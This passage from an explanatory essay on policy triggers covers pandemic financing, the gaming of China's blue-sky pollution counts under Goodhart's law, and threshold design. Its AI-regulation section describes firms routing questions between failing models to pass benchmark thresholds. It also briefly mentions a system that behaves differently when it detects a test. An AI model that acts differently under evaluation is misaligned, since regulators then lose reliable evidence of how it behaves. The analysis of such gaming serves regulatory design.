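The schemes differ partly because their hazards differ. Bangladesh has decades of river measurements and very accurate forecasts, but nobody can predict a new virus so well. When an earthquake struck Haiti in 2010, a Caribbean insurance fund announced its payment within hours, because the trigger was the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments record immediately. For the early days of an outbreak, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, suggest that yes-or-no signs may work better than counts. One such sign is whether a new virus is spreading steadily between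 people.

### Blue-sky days and Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Thresholds are especially vulnerable because a tiny change in a figure near the line can change the outcome completely.

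From 2000, Chinese cities published a daily air pollution index on a scale of 0 to 500, and officials called any day at or below 100 a "blue sky" day. From 2003, a city could win a national environmental award only if at least 80 per cent of its days were blue-sky days, and from 2007 at least 85 per cent had to be. Local officials reported the readings, and the central government could not check them all.

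Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, examined 126,688 daily readings from 37 large cities. Pollution depends heavily on the weather, so nobody can steer it to an exact value, and neighbouring values should be about equally common. Yet 1,005 readings were exactly 100 and only 509 were 101. To measure the drop, they fitted a smooth curve to the readings on each side of 100 and compared the heights of the two curves at that point. From 2000 to 2002, readings just above 100 were about 34 per cent less common than readings just below it. From 2003 to 2006, after the award required a set share of blue-sky days, they were about 62 per cent less common.

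The jump was about 79 per cent in cities that won the award, against 41 per cent in the others. Winners were also more likely to report readings just below the line late in the year, when they still needed many blue-sky days to qualify. Visibility and satellite readings of haze, which played no part in the award, showed no matching jump, so it is unlikely that cities were cleaning the air just enough to reach 100.

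Other researchers found the same pattern. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) found suspicious jumps in the pollution data from about half of the cities it studied, mostly on days when false reporting was hardest to notice. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China’s Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days each year. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the line and none just over it, according to TIME's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

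Chen and colleagues found that the index still rose and fell with visibility and the satellite readings, so it could show broad changes in pollution. But the count of blue-sky days was misleading. Beijing reported 11 more of them in 2009 than in 2008, although the average index on those days rose from 66 to 71, according to data that end in October 2009.

A regulator could make this trick less rewarding by using the yearly average, because changing one reading from 101 to 100 adds a blue-sky day but lowers the average by only 0.003 points. Officials could still understate the worst days. A later study found signs of under-reporting in four of five Chinese cities from 2015 to 2017, mainly when pollution was high, according to RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China*. A regulator therefore also needs a second measurement from someone with nothing to gain,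 which would also make the two indicators more independent.

### Which tests can firms game?

A firm can sometimes pass a test without falsifying anything. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator who sees only an AI system's results and not its inner workings. They proved that a rule can lead every firm with a failing system to stay out of the market, and every firm with a passing one to enter, only if the failing results form a closed, convex set. "Closed" means that a result exactly on the line counts as failing. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing systems also fails.

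Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to answer at least 60 per cent of medical questions and 60 per cent of legal questions correctly. A firm has two models that both fail.

| | Medical | Legal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Model B | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| Each question sent to A or B at random | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |

The firm can pass both tests without improving either model by sending each question to one of them at random. The regulator could refuse such mixtures, but it would then also refuse an honest firm whose single model scores 67.5 per cent on both subjects, because the results look the same. Checklists with several requirements usually have this weakness, and so do rules about the worst result in any group.

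Firms cannot game a threshold on a single average by mixing models. If the regulator required an average above 70 per cent, both models and the mixture would fail. But an average can hide serious faults. A model that scored 95 per cent in medicine and 50 per cent in law would pass. A regulator must therefore choose between a rule that firms can game by mixing and one that lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Singh and colleagues also assume that firms stay out when they expect to lose money, and their result does not cover a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

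### Automatic or discretionary?

An automatic trigger is quick and protects officials from pressure once a crisis starts, because they have already decided when to act. Madhav and colleagues say that a good trigger is simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed beforehand. The pandemic bonds were objective but not simple, with a prospectus of 386 pages. A discretionary trigger can deal with events that nobody foresaw, as the cash fund did in Congo, but it also allows political concerns to influence the decision. Researchers who examined how WHO's committees decide whether to declare an international emergency found that they had applied the criteria inconsistently.

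People who gain from a high or low threshold should not be the only ones who set it. Investors in the pandemic bonds wanted a trigger that rarely fired, and AI companies that set their own capability thresholds have a similar interest. Designers also tend to prepare for the last disaster, so Madhav and colleagues advise testing a trigger against simulated events as well as past ones.

Whoever measures the indicator should not benefit from the result. Chinese cities had a reason to underreport pollution, while a government that will receive aid when cases pass a threshold has a reason to overreport them. International agencies can check such figures, but they mostly get them from the same governments. A trigger can also penalize countries for reporting honestly. South Africa faced travel bans after it became the first country to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and Madhav and colleagues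 think that agreeing on rules for travel bans in advance could make such reactions less likely.

Deciding who can suspend the action is harder. Most bank regulators ignored the guide for raising extra capital and had none to release in 2020, so a rule that officials may freely disregard can have no effect. But a rule that nobody can stop would be dangerous, because in the example there is still a 38 per cent chance of a false alarm after two warnings. Lawyers at the law firm Brown Rudnick suggested that investors in future pandemic bonds could vote on whether to pay out, but those investors would lose money if the bonds paid out.

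A sensible compromise is to make first-level measures light and fully automatic, since a false alarm then does little harm. More burdensome second-level measures could also start by default, but a named official with no stake in the outcome could suspend them for a short, fixed period by publishing the reasons. The measures would resume unless the official produced new evidence. Where a delay of a few days does no great harm, or the indicator is new and unproven, it may be better for officials to decide before any action starts, as they did with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021.

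A trigger also needs an end date. The pandemic bonds matured in July 2020 and the World Bank did not renew them, while a permanent law would have had to be repealed. China's environmental award was nearly permanent, and Chen and colleagues knew of no city that had lost it. Before renewing a trigger, officials can check how often it has fired. The flood indicator in the example should give a warning in about 116 of 1,000 districts a year. If it gives warnings in 300, either floods have become much more likely or the indicator is less accurate than its designers thought, and officials should find out which before they rely on it again.
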